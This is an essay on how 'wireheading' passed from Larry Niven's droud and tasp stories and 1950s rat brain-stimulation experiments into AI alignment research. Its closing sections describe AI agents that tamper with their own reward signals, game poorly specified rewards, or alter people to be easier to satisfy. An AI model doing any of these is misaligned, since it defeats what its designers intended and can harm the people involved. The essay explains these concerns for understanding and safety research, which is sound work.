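# Larry Niven's wireheads, the droud and the tasp, and how "wireheading" became a term in AI alignment

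## The droud and the current addict in "Death by Ecstasy" (1969)

In artificial intelligence, "wireheading" is a failure in which a program takes control of its reward signal instead of earning reward as its designers intended. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, the "agent", tries out actions and receives a number, the reward signal, as a score for them. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high number. The designers choose the number to stand for something they want. For example, a parcel-sorting robot might earn one point for each parcel in the right bin. But training pushes the robot to get points, and to sort parcels only as a way of getting them. The robot would be wireheading if it found out how to write points straight into its own score and left the parcels on the belt.

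The term "wireheading" came to AI from science fiction, where wireheads are people who run electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Many of the best-known wireheads appear in the work of the American writer Larry Niven. Niven published a first story in 1964 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Niven, Larry*, spent most of the following decade on Known Space, a future history whose stories share one timeline and one set of alien species. The detective stories about Gil Hamilton, a policeman with limited psychic powers, are set early in that timeline. The Ringworld novels are set much later, and in them Niven added the tasp, which gives the same pleasure from a distance, and made the hero, Louis Wu, an addict. Current addiction drives the plot of the first Hamilton story, which the magazine *Galaxy* printed in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and Niven's collections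 carry as "Death by Ecstasy".

### Rats, levers and current

The physiology in the story was about fifteen years old when Niven used it. In 1953 James Olds, an experimental psychologist with little experience of physiology, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Olds planned to implant electrodes in rats and study the effects of stimulating a midbrain region that controls sleep. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him the surgery. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight" and reports that the electrode in Olds's first rat ended up far forward of its target.

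Olds gave this rat brief shocks by hand as it wandered about, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had last been shocked. In his 1956 account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds says the experimenters at first took this for curiosity. On the second day they gave the rat a shock for every step towards a different corner, and it got there within five minutes. After that they could steer it to almost any spot in the box.

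In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let each rat press a large lever to send current to an electrode in its brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for another thirty minutes. The experimenters divided the time into thirty-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. If the share was higher with the current on, stimulation at that site was rewarding; if it was lower, the rat was avoiding it; and if there was no difference, the site was neutral. They found sites of all three kinds. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, pressed frequently and for long periods. Olds and Milner called this reward's control over behaviour "extreme,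 possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

This result is about lever pressing. Popular accounts often add that the rats starved, but that comes from a later experiment.

Olds's 1956 account describes a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours. The experimenters put it in a T-shaped runway with mash in both arms and gave it a brain shock halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, never going on to the food. This was a short test of one animal after only a day's fast. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, then measured how strong the pull was. Rats got three brain shocks at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to another lever for three more, while the shock to their feet grew steadily worse. Well-fed rats running for brain current put up with far more pain than rats running for food after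 a day without any.

How often a rat pressed the lever depended largely on where the electrode was placed. With electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small region low in the brain that helps to regulate eating and drinking, rats often pressed 5,000 times an hour. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24. Olds took this as a sign of satiation.

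The starving rats come from Routtenberg and Lindy's 1965 paper, *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, in which hungry rats had a limited time each day to press one bar for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed for the current and starved, while those with electrodes in the septal area, the site of Olds and Milner's famous 1954 result, kept eating and maintained their weight. A French teaching page from ENS Lyon merges the two experiments by describing a rat that has a septal electrode, as in 1954, and no longer takes the time to eat, as in 1965. Because the daily sessions were short, each minute at one bar was a minute lost at the other, so the experiment doesn't show what the same rats would do with food and current available all day.

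It is harder to say whether the current felt good. Norgren recalls that psychologists in the 1950s took reward to mean pleasure, and the phrase "pleasure centre" stuck. According to the review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the electrodes may have caused rather little pleasure, though they certainly caused wanting. When experimenters stimulated rats without making them work for it, the rats would suddenly start to eat, drink or mate. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes pressed buttons for more current and also felt abrupt urges to drink or have sex. The wireheading entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, includes the same caution that most imagined forms of wireheading would make a person want to continue without making them happy.

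Fiction writers used the idea well before Niven. A contributor to the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* traced the device, though not the word, to Cordwainer Smith's "Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!", published in April 1959, less than three years after Olds described the pleasure centres in *Scientific American*. Another contributor remembered something similar in William Burroughs's novel *Naked Lunch*, also from 1959, but did not look up the passage. Besides the device, Niven's story has a name for the equipment, a recognised kind of person who uses it, a settled public opinion of such people, and a murder that would be impossible without it.

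### Room 1809

In the extract reprinted on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page, the story opens on November 2, 2123, when a judge grants a permit to enter a Los Angeles apartment. Earth has eighteen billion people, privacy is scarce, and the law protects it. The tenant, Owen Jennison, is two weeks behind on his rent and answers neither the door nor the phone. The manager goes in with a police officer and finds Jennison dead in an armchair. Jennison's identity papers name Gil Hamilton as next of kin, so the police call Hamilton, the story's narrator, who works for the ARM, the United Nations police. Hamilton and Jennison once spent three years mining asteroids together.

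Jennison has starved to death. A month's growth of beard covers half his face, and he is grinning, but the grin is poor evidence that he died happy: "Little more than dried skin covered the natural grin of his skull." A small black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, and an electric cord runs from it to a wall socket. Niven then identifies the device: "The cylinder was a droud, a current addict's transformer."

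According to the Larry Niven Wiki, a surgeon first implants a wire that runs from the outside of the head to the pleasure centre of the brain. The addict then plugs one end of the droud into the wire and the other into a source of current. A transformer has to reduce the current from a wall socket to a level a brain can survive. (Olds's rats received between 5 and 100 millionths of an ampere.) The wire is the permanent part, although some retellings treat the droud itself as the implant. The murder plot depends on the droud being removable.

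Olds had almost everything described here in 1953, except the surgery on a human being. Norgren describes the first rat's equipment as thin wires running from the electrode to a step-down transformer, with a control for the strength of the current and a switch to interrupt it. Niven's addict wears the same equipment on his head. Later rats, however, had to press a pedal for every pulse. In the 1958 apparatus, each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press it again to get more. Jennison's droud delivered current for as long as it stayed plugged in, so, unlike the rats, he could keep getting the reward by doing nothing and would have had to act to stop it.

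Niven's future society has little pity for current addicts. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* explains that everyone who has the operation knows addiction is certain to follow, and so is considered to have asked for it, even though it means living as a barely functional human being. The argument has some force because it places the blame at the one moment when the future addict could still think the matter over soberly, and it doesn't pretend that he has much choice afterwards. But it rests entirely on consent to the surgery, so it gives no reason to blame someone who was wired without consenting.

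Hamilton does not believe that Jennison consented. His first reasons are details that do not fit the man he knew. Jennison was a Belter, a citizen of the mining settlements in the asteroid belt, and Belters own very little and guard it closely. Some spend a fortune decorating the inside of a spacesuit. Hamilton expects at least a keepsake or two, such as a phial of dust from Mars or the piece of nickel-iron that surgeons once took out of Jennison's chest, but the apartment holds one set of street clothes, a paper shirt, a pair of shoes and an overnight case, all new. Jennison's hair has an Earth cut, though he had worn the Belter's strip all his life. He also never phoned Hamilton, his closest friend on the planet.

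Julio Ordaz, the Los Angeles detective on the case, can explain some of this. A man who has flown alone in a tiny cabin for three months at a stretch would not mind a small room. Jennison might have avoided Hamilton because Hamilton is a policeman, and Hamilton concedes that his friend could have been involved in something shady, since Belters treat smuggling as a kind of sport. Ordaz's best suggestion is that perhaps Jennison did not notice his surroundings. That would explain the room, because a man with a wire in his pleasure centre would not care about having a window. It is a weaker explanation for the missing keepsakes, which Jennison would have owned and guarded before he ever felt the current. Hamilton objects mainly to the idea of suicide. He can imagine Jennison in trouble, but not killing himself over it, least of all in a place like this.

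So either Jennison chose the wire and let himself die, or someone else forced it on him. The story's first title hints at organleggers, criminals who sell human organs for transplant on the black market. When the call comes, Hamilton has already spent months pursuing a gang of them led by a man named Loren. The SFF Remembrance reviewer calls the organ trade the crux of the mystery.

### A cord too short to stand up with

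Pollack's *O Brave New World*, a short piece about the danger of hackers taking over brain implants, summarizes how the murder works. The killer attaches a droud to the victim's head, and the current makes him an addict regardless of what he wanted before. The power cord is too short for him to move away without unplugging himself, which he cannot bring himself to do, so he stays where he is until he starves.

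The detail of the short cord comes from Pollack. The SFF Remembrance reviewer agrees that somebody made Jennison an addict, but says only that he was connected in such a way that he could not escape. Niven's opening scene, which shows the cord and the wall socket, would fit either description. In Pollack's account, Jennison could have freed himself at any moment with one hand, while the reviewer's wording could also describe a man behind a locked door.

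Jennison could easily have got food and water. His room has a kitchen alcove that folds into the wall, and when Hamilton arrives it is out, with its basin a few steps from the chair. Tenants can phone the supermarket on the third floor to have food sent up. Jennison would have needed to be off the current for only a few minutes, and could then have plugged himself in again for as long as he liked. Even an addict who cared only about getting as much current as possible would have stopped to eat, because dying would prevent him from getting any more. Jennison dies because, every time he considers stopping, the next few minutes of current outweigh everything after them, including all the later pleasure he could have had by stopping to eat.

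The rat experiments make the plan partly believable. Rats stimulated in the hypothalamus in the 1965 study did give up food for current until they starved, so in that respect Niven was extrapolating from a real result. The plan's weak point is that one accidental tug on the cord would interrupt the current and give Jennison a chance to get up and eat. Olds's experiments give mixed evidence about what he would do then. When the experimenters turned off the current in the lever box, the first rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, which does not look much like craving, though a single free shock was enough to start it pressing again. But in a maze, Olds found that rats hurried to the lever on the first run of the day, after a night without current and with no free shock to remind them. Their average time for that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth.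 If people are like the rats in the maze, an accident with the plug would probably not have saved Jennison, because he would have put it back in.

The murder also doesn't depend on the ecstasy in the title, because the killer only needs to be sure that the victim will keep preferring not to pull the plug. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that electrodes in the laboratory may have produced a great deal of wanting and hardly any pleasure. If Jennison's had done the same, he would have sat in the chair just as long, but the experience would have been much worse.

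The killer can therefore leave Jennison unguarded, because only Jennison could rescue himself, and with the wire in he doesn't want to. The killer doesn't need to hide the body either. A current addict who had paid for the operation and then forgotten to eat would look much the same at first sight, down to the cord in the wall, and most people in 2123 would say he had brought it on himself.

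## The tasp in Ringworld and Louis Wu's addiction in The Ringworld Engineers

In "Death by Ecstasy," the wire has to go in through the skull, so becoming a current addict requires an operation. The tasp, introduced in *Ringworld* (1970), works from a distance, so one person can use it on another without consent, and the target may not know that anyone is nearby. The sequel, *The Ringworld Engineers*, returns to the wire, with the hero, Louis Wu, as the addict. EBSCO's *Ringworld and The Ringworld Engineers* dates the sequel to 1979, while Kirkus Reviews lists a release date of March 18, 1980.

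### "Making someone's day"

The tasp is a human invention. According to Reactor's *Ringworld 40th Anniversary* (2010), a series of essays by fans of the book, it induces a current directly in the pleasure centre of humans and of Kzinti, a species of large, catlike carnivores. A changing magnetic field does induce a current in any conductor in its path, including brain tissue, and doctors use this effect in transcranial magnetic stimulation. But they have to hold a coil against the patient's head, and the effect fades quickly with depth, whereas Niven's tasp reaches deep into the brain of someone walking past.

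On Earth, pranksters hide in parks and use the tasp on strangers. The slang for this is "making their day", and some pranksters may mean it kindly, since the jolt lifts the stranger's anger or gloom. The encyclopedia entry *Tasp* and Jimmy Akin's blog post *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* both describe the habit as common. According to *Tasp*, Gil Hamilton's police force, the ARM, eventually banned it.

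There is good reason to ban using the tasp on strangers. A strong jolt leaves its target as helpless as severe pain would, which is dangerous for somebody crossing a road. Repeated use at low levels is also addictive, and a person who depends on the tasp and can't get it may sink into a depression that ends in madness or suicide.

The target's opinion is a poor guide to whether the prankster did any harm. Someone who has just had the best moment of their life will probably not complain, and may well ask for another. But the jolt produced that request, and if it counted as consent, anyone could justify using a tasp on anyone. In Known Space, using one on a person who hasn't agreed beforehand is a violation, however much the person enjoys it. The usual scorn for current addicts doesn't apply to the stranger in the park either, because the stranger didn't choose the jolt.

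### Nessus, Speaker and Prill

Nessus, a Pierson's puppeteer, uses the tasp more than any other character in *Ringworld*. Puppeteers are three-legged, two-headed herbivores whose philosophy is based on cowardice, and they consider Nessus insane because he takes risks. In 2850 he recruits Louis Wu, who is bored and celebrating his 200th birthday, for an expedition to the Ringworld, an artificial band around a distant star with the land area of three million Earths. They are joined by a young woman named Teela Brown and by Speaker-to-Animals, a Kzin and junior diplomat who, according to EBSCO, was trained to deal with other species without killing them by reflex.

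Nessus, a member of a timid species, is therefore sharing a spaceship with Speaker, a predator. In another essay in Reactor's series, David Sooby describes Speaker as continually trying to take control of the expedition and often urging it to attack. The puppeteers have miniaturised the human tasp and implanted it in one of Nessus's heads, so Speaker can't take it without attacking Nessus, who can use it to stop him.

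The tasp stops Speaker as a stun gun would, except that it feels wonderful. The greater threat is addiction, because each time he rebels and is stopped, he comes closer to needing Nessus. A Kzin who worked this out would have a good reason to behave. Speaker does learn some restraint by the end of the novel, but Sooby suggests that this came from the Man-Kzin Wars, which cut the Kzinti to less than an eighth of their former numbers and taught the survivors to think before acting. Those wars had ended long before the expedition set out, however, and they hadn't kept Speaker from trying to take it over, so the tasp seems at least as likely an explanation.

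Nessus treats Halrloprillalar, or Prill, much worse. The travellers meet her in a floating police station after an automatic trap for speeding vehicles catches them. She once served on a starship, providing sex for the male crew, and came home to find that the Ringworld's civilisation had collapsed. At first she has the upper hand and seduces Louis, according to SciFi Mind, "by playing him like an instrument". Then Nessus uses the tasp on her until she is dependent on it, and she joins the expedition.

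It isn't entirely clear what she becomes dependent on. SciFi Mind's summary describes her as addicted to Louis, or in love with him. According to TV Tropes, Nessus uses the tasp to enslave her to Louis's will. In both versions she is devoted to Louis, although Nessus controls the tasp. Ordinary conditioning could explain this, because an animal that repeatedly gets a reward in someone's company can become attached to that person, even if someone else supplies the reward.

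In TV Tropes' account, Louis is disgusted, refuses to take advantage of Prill, and helps her break the addiction. SciFi Mind's shorter summary includes no cure, and Prill simply stays with the crew to help. Even if TV Tropes' version is right, Louis still benefits from what Nessus did. In EBSCO's plot summary, a native spacewoman, evidently Prill, helps the team escape from the Ringworld, so Louis gets home partly through help that Nessus first obtained with the tasp. If Louis had freed her from the addiction by then, she may have helped willingly, but it would be hard for anyone, including Prill, to be sure.

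A droud alone gives nobody this kind of hold over an addict, who needs only a wall socket once the wire is in. A tasp addict needs another person to press the switch, and that person can press it after obedience and refuse after defiance. Deciding to quit doesn't help much either, because the tasp works just as well on unwilling people, whereas someone with a droud can at least throw it away.

### Louis Wu under the wire

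Louis is not an addict in *Ringworld*. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Ringworld Engineers*, the sequel takes place 23 years later, and Louis has wasted his life as a wirehead since he came home. *The Ringworld Engineers Book Review* says he spent most of the time between the two books "under the wire", Niven's slang for being on the current. According to *Tasp*, his addiction began when somebody used a tasp on him in a park.

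If so, Louis had seen what a tasp did to Prill and later succumbed to one himself. His case also complicates how addicts are usually judged. Unlike Jennison, he may well have asked for the operation, but only after a stranger had given him the craving it satisfies.

Louis also survives for years on the kind of current that killed Jennison in about a month, partly because he uses a timer. Akin describes it as so complicated that Louis cannot simply reactivate the droud when a session ends, which leaves him some time to do things like eat. Unlike Jennison, he has to act to keep the current coming, and meanwhile he has a chance to notice that he is hungry. The timer helps because Louis can set it up in advance, while the current is off and a meal still seems worth having, though it does not reduce his craving.

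Louis loses control of the schedule when the Hindmost, a deposed leader of the puppeteers and the mate of Nessus, kidnaps him and Speaker, who has since earned the name Chmeee. The Hindmost hopes to regain his position by finding a device on the Ringworld that can turn one substance into another, and he needs both captives to cooperate.

Fandom's *The Ringworld Engineers* describes Louis at this point as addicted to a tasp, but Fantasy Literature and *Tasp* both give him a wire in the brain. The Hindmost therefore doesn't need to fire anything at Louis. According to *Tasp*, he can control Louis by controlling access to the droud and metering out the current, and he controls Chmeee by threatening his status. Louis had previously relied on a timer to ration the current and keep him alive. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Ringworld Engineers* confirms that the addiction gives the Hindmost power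 over Louis, who struggles to quit the droud to escape the puppeteer's control. A droud can thus make its user as dependent on a master as a tasp can, provided that the master controls the supply.

This arrangement has a weakness that Nessus's did not, because it works only while Louis still wants the current enough to obey for it. In the first chapter of *Ringworld's Children* (2004), a later novel in the series, Louis remembers giving up the droud by handing it to Chmeee and watching the Kzin "batter it to bits". Macmillan publishes the chapter as an extract. Louis's method was sensible because he had to be firm only long enough to hand the droud over. If he changed his mind a minute later, it would already be destroyed.

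The reviewer at Kara.Reviews finds the recovery a little quick but says Niven makes clear that Louis is still often tempted. She also thinks the addiction makes him more sympathetic than he was in the first book. As Louis recovers, he thinks more clearly and gets better at working out who built the Ringworld and how to save it.

### The plant in the control room

The Ringworld has drifted off centre and will soon hit its sun. Louis looks for the place from which its builders controlled and repaired it, and finds the machinery there, along with a plant called tree-of-life.

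The Pak built the Ringworld. In Niven's future history, a Pak begins adult life as a "breeder" and, on eating tree-of-life, changes into a "protector", a hugely intelligent being with an overpowering instinct to defend its descendants. Humans are the mutated descendants of Pak breeders who settled on Earth, where the plant would not grow. They still respond to tree-of-life, which is dangerous for anyone past middle age, and Louis is well over 200. According to Fandom, he nearly gives in and eats the fruit, and resists only because he is used to coping with his longing for the current. *The Ringworld Engineers Book Review* also describes the addiction as becoming a "providential plot point" at the end.

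Niven's idea is believable up to a point. Louis has already wanted something overwhelmingly, gone without it and found he could bear the craving. A man who had never been an addict would face such a craving for the first time with the fruit within reach. But practice with one craving doesn't seem to help Louis with all of them. The same review calls it funny that he can resist anything except sex.

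Teela Brown, who stayed behind after the first expedition, has become a protector. She knows how to save the Ringworld, but the only method would kill five per cent of its inhabitants, about 1.5 trillion people, and her instincts forbid it. She needs someone without those instincts to do it for her. If Louis had eaten the fruit, he might have died or become a protector with the same inhibition. Because he resists, he can carry out the plan, including the killing. The Kara.Reviews reviewer objects that Niven could have given him a third option and chose not to.

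More than a decade later, at the start of *Ringworld's Children*, someone tests Louis again. He climbs out of an automatic medical machine, gets into the Hindmost's private cabin and sees a droud on a table. He knows his own no longer exists, so this one must be a replacement, and he takes it for bait. His hand creeps to the back of his head to find the socket, but the machine has rebuilt his skull without it, and he laughs wildly.

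The Hindmost's automated voice then starts to direct him to a source of current. Louis interrupts, "No. Breakfast." He eats fruit, an omelet, potatoes and a waffle, with the droud in his pocket. Jennison starved a few steps from a kitchen, so this is about as complete a recovery as Niven could have shown. But the missing socket makes it hard to know how much of the recovery is Louis's own doing. He had reached for the socket before thinking, and Niven never has to show what Louis would have done if it had been there.

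### Thirty generations of current addicts

By Louis's time the wire has been around for centuries. Early in *The Ringworld Engineers*, Niven claims that wireheading is so easy and so powerful that it has become an evolutionary pressure. People without the self-control to leave it alone get hooked, neglect everything else and don't reproduce, so later generations descend from the people who could resist.

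The time scale is reasonable. Jennison dies in 2123 and the sequel takes place in 2873, 750 years later, which is enough for thirty generations of 25 years. Niven's characters have a drug that keeps them young for centuries, though, so the number of generations could be much smaller. Selection would also require that susceptibility to the wire runs in families, as susceptibility to other addictions does, and that addicts have fewer children than everyone else, which is more likely if they starve at twenty than if they get wired after raising a family. This is more modest than the human breeding in *Ringworld*, where the puppeteers believe that Teela Brown has inherited good luck because her ancestors won a lottery for the right to have children.

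Louis fits the theory awkwardly, since he comes after all that selection and still becomes addicted. The park prank may explain why. This kind of selection would favour people who refuse the operation, which wouldn't protect them from a stranger hiding with a tasp. Louis does show unusual self-control in quitting.

Niven has said that his futures generally have this kind of downside. In 2003, a reader asked him in Slashdot's *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr. Larry Niven* whether the grimmer inventions in his stories, such as the black market in organs and the suppression of dangerous technology, were meant as cautions. Niven replied that they were all warnings, but that most of his career had gone into "the dark sides of bright futures". He gave the example of organlegging, which he called the dark side of longevity and advanced medicine.

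Neither the question nor the answer mentions wireheads, but it's easy to think of a bright side for them. Akin, who was writing because American regulators were considering a nerve stimulator for people with depression, compared the device to a crude droud. A severely depressed patient might have good reason to want a doctor with a tasp.

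## How the word "wirehead" passed from fiction into AI research

Niven's 1969 story introduced the current addict, but it may not contain the word "wirehead", which is usually credited to it. In the opening pages, which AbeBooks reprints, Niven writes of a "current addict". The SFF Remembrance reviewer also uses that term, and explains the whole premise without using "wirehead".

The best evidence for when Niven first used the word comes from the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*. One reader there dated it to *The Ringworld Engineers*, and another checked the earlier stories. The second reader browsed through "Death by Ecstasy" in *The Long ARM of Gil Hamilton*, a collection of the detective stories, and found only "current addiction". "Wirehead" appeared in the second Hamilton story, "The Defenseless Dead", which came out in 1973 in Roger Elwood's anthology *Ten Tomorrows*, according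 to Inventaire's *The Defenseless Dead*.

The reader could have missed the word while browsing, and Niven could have changed the wording between the magazine and the collection. But the reader was looking for this particular word, and because the story's victim has a wire in his head, Niven would have had many chances to use it if he already had it in 1969. Unless someone finds the word in the 1969 text, 1973 is the better date for it, and the usual account probably gives the date the idea first appeared instead.

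Dictionaries don't settle the matter. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists "organlegging" under 1969 but not "wirehead". It doesn't list "wirehead" under 1973 either, where the reader in the thread had seen it, so the word's absence under 1969 is weak evidence against the usual account. SF Words (2003), a glossary by the programmer Eric Raymond, credits "organlegger" to "Death by Ecstasy" and includes "rishathra", Niven's word for sex between intelligent species, but has no entry for "wirehead".

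Even 1973 is only the earliest use anyone in the thread found. The philosopher Stephen Clark wrongly named "The Defenseless Dead" as the origin of another word, "corpsicle", meaning a frozen person awaiting revival. According to Inventaire, Frederik Pohl had used that word in a 1969 novel and had published an earlier spelling of it in 1966. Niven could have picked up "wirehead" from someone else too.

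One candidate is William Burroughs. The contributor who remembered wired pleasure centres in *Naked Lunch* also thought the characters were called wireheads. A reader who owned the book in Spanish didn't remember any such thing, and nobody quoted a passage. The book is famous and easy to search, so the claim deserves little weight without a quotation.

### Other authors' wireheads

Other writers soon put electrodes in their characters' pleasure centres. In Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons implant forty electrodes in Harry Benson's brain to control his seizures. Some of the stimulation reaches his pleasure centre, which rewards the seizures and makes them more frequent.

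Spider Robinson's "God Is an Iron" appeared in the magazine *Omni* in May 1979 and became, with slight changes, the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). In it, a young woman named Karen Scholz tries to kill herself by leaving the current on permanently, so that she no longer wants food or drink. Jennison is killed by the same method, but Scholz chooses it. The novel's villain, Jacques, can also enslave people with ecstasy from a distance, much as Nessus does with the tasp.

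Robinson therefore has close equivalents of both of Niven's devices. He could have got the wire from the rat experiments, as Niven did, but laboratory research is a less likely source for pleasure at a distance. Judging by the resemblance, he had probably read Niven. Summaries of *Mindkiller* call Karen's method "wireheading". If Robinson used that word himself, it was in print by 1982.

The idea also spread under other names. The person who started the thread fondly remembered the "buttonheads" in F. Paul Wilson's future history. Another contributor described a scene from Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* series in which a grandmother, mother and daughter lie emaciated in one room, wired to consoles and injecting drugs. The contributor recalled that somebody probably came in every few days to clean them and attach a bag of liquid food, an arrangement that would have kept Jennison alive.

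Bruce Sterling used the word more loosely. In his Shaper/Mechanist stories, a wirehead is anyone who can link their mind to a computer or another machine, whether or not the link gives pleasure.

Programmers gave the word another meaning. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications equipment, or as an expert in local networks. The entry derives this sense, "probably", from science fiction slang for someone addicted to electrical brain stimulation.

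The entry's "probably" is about right, because English speakers readily attach "-head" to whatever a person is keen on, as in "gearhead", and a network engineer could have been called a wirehead without any influence from fiction. But the entry shows that whoever wrote it knew the older meaning. FOLDOC's *wirehead* (1995), a copy of the entry in an online dictionary of computing, is dated February 28, 1995. By then, people who worked with computers could read that "wirehead" was science fiction's name for a brain-stimulation addict. The entry doesn't mention Niven, so anyone who learned the word there would have known that it came from science fiction but not from which writer.

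### Wireheading as a proposal

Novelists had mostly used the wire to ruin or kill a character. In the 1990s, some transhumanists, people who want to use technology to change human nature, began to discuss wireheading as something people might actually do. The British philosopher David Pearce, who argues that biotechnology could and should abolish suffering, gave one website the address wireheading.com. Pearce (2026) dates the original site to 1999 in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*.

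That makes it the oldest firmly dated use of the "-ing" form in this history. It is unlikely to be the first, because someone who picks a word for a web address usually expects visitors to know it already, and Robinson may have used it two decades earlier. Adding "-ing" to "wirehead" changes its meaning from a kind of person, despised in Niven's stories, to something a person can do, so one can ask whether it is a good idea.

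Pearce's answer is mostly no. In a later version of the essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he complains that people who hear about life without suffering think of either soma, the drug that keeps citizens docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or a rat pressing a lever until it dies of neglect. He considers both images unfair to what he has in mind, which is a population genetically designed to live at different levels of well-being, so that people would still have better and worse days but no misery. He calls both electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps".

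Pearce does think wires have one great advantage over ordinary pleasures. People tire of food, drink and sex, but he says they would never tire of having their pleasure centres stimulated. The rat experiments don't fully support this, since Olds saw signs of satiation in the animals with septal electrodes.

Jessica Taylor made a more favourable case in *Wireheading* (2012), a student paper for a course taught by Hank Greely. The paper describes a device that raises a person's "set point", the psychologists' term for the level of happiness people tend to return to after good or bad news, while leaving the usual ups and downs. Taylor argues that if doctors may raise a depressed patient to the average set point, it is hard to see what would be wrong with raising an average person above it. What counts as normal depends on who decides, and a group of depressed cynics could dismiss everyone else's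 happiness as false.

Taylor concludes that most people would be satisfied with a moderate amount of stimulation and would not end up like Jennison. The main evidence comes from Robert Heath, who put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients at Tulane University in the early 1950s. One depressed man stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour with a remote control, and the staff had to take the control away. But Heath said that people who feel good do not stimulate themselves constantly.

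This is weak support for a consumer product. Heath's patients were all seriously ill, so their cases can't show much about healthy customers, and Taylor also reports that one woman became addicted to a brain implant intended to relieve pain. As a safeguard, Taylor proposes that users set their own maximum, and that anyone who wants a higher one first spend some time without the device. Louis Wu's timer works on a similar principle.

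Taylor also writes that "the name comes from Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories." She thinks wireheading might do people good, but in Niven's future a person who takes it up has thrown his life away.

### From people to machines

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing a benevolent mind. In it he set out to describe the architecture such a mind would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. It is the oldest work in a list of theoretical discussions of wireheading in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026).

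How the word came to be applied to machines can only be inferred. In his abstract, Yudkowsky anticipates a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind", using the vocabulary of the movement that Pearce was writing for. The mailing lists where transhumanists discussed both brain implants and future AI are a likely place for this change. An AI designer could also have taken the word directly from Niven or the Jargon File. Somebody in AI is less likely to have invented it independently, because by 2001 the addict sense had been in print for at least 28 years.

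Researchers could describe the problem without the word "wirehead". Also in 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building an AI that would learn to recognise "long-term life satisfaction" in people and treat it as its reward. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard later explained that the AI could get more reward by altering people so that they were easier to satisfy. Hibbard called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and cited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey on that problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 paper on agents that interfere with their own inputs uses "delusion" in its title, not "wirehead".

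Steve Omohundro's 2008 essay "The Basic AI Drives" is also on Africa and Ting's list. An undated essay, *The Wirehead Problem*, describes Omohundro's position as close to Yudkowsky's. Both thought the answer was to build an agent that doesn't want to change its goals and will defend them. The essay explains that the simpler remedy of making an agent feel revulsion at the thought of altering its own goals fails because the agent would have a reason to hire someone else to do it. By this point the word referred to a different danger from the one in Owen Jennison's case, since the agent might seek out the wire itself rather than have somebody attach it.

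By the middle of the next decade, "wireheading" was an accepted technical term, and researchers were beginning to attribute a scientific origin to it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a survey in 2014 on keeping a machine's reward function intact. Its abstract introduces wireheading as direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre and calls it "a well-known concept in neuroscience". This fairly describes the concept, but neuroscientists had their own names for it, such as "intracranial self-stimulation", and the word "wirehead" came from fiction.

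In the same year, Tomasik (2014) used "wirehead" as a verb meaning to fake one's own reward signals, with or without a wire, and applied it to animals and AI systems alike. Tomasik speculates that many creatures avoid wireheading either because they are not intelligent enough to discover how or because they are intelligent enough to see that it would defeat the goals they already have.

Everitt and Hutter used the word in the title of their 2016 paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their abstract describes an agent with an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor" and refers to "the so-called wireheading problem". "So-called" suggests that they expected some readers to find the name odd, but the abstract doesn't explain where it came from. Africa and Ting's paper cites Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, on a neighbouring problem,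 reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by means its designers didn't intend. The example given is game-playing agents that found bugs which inflated their scores.

Outside research papers, people used "wireheading" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. A 2021 article in The Next Web illustrates wireheading with a cleaning robot that gets reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses and pours the fluid down the sink. The article treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for the same glitch. By Africa and Ting's definitions, the robot is reward hacking but not wireheading, because its gauge correctly measures the fluid used and the designers' mistake was to reward that. To wirehead, the robot would have to tamper with the gauge. Africa and Ting keep the terms apart because the remedies differ. Designers need to fix the first problem by choosing a better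 thing to measure, and the second by keeping the robot away from the measuring equipment.

The narrower definition is also closer to Niven's fiction. Jennison's current stimulates the pleasure center of his brain directly, whatever is happening around him. He doesn't get the pleasure by cheating at a task that normally earns it.

### Niven or the rats

Africa and Ting, whose paper first appeared in November 2025, don't mention Niven. They write that the term "originates from experiments" in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food, and they cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper. But Olds and Milner called what they had found "positive reinforcement", and they didn't give their rats a choice between current and food. Taylor's student essay gives the better etymology.

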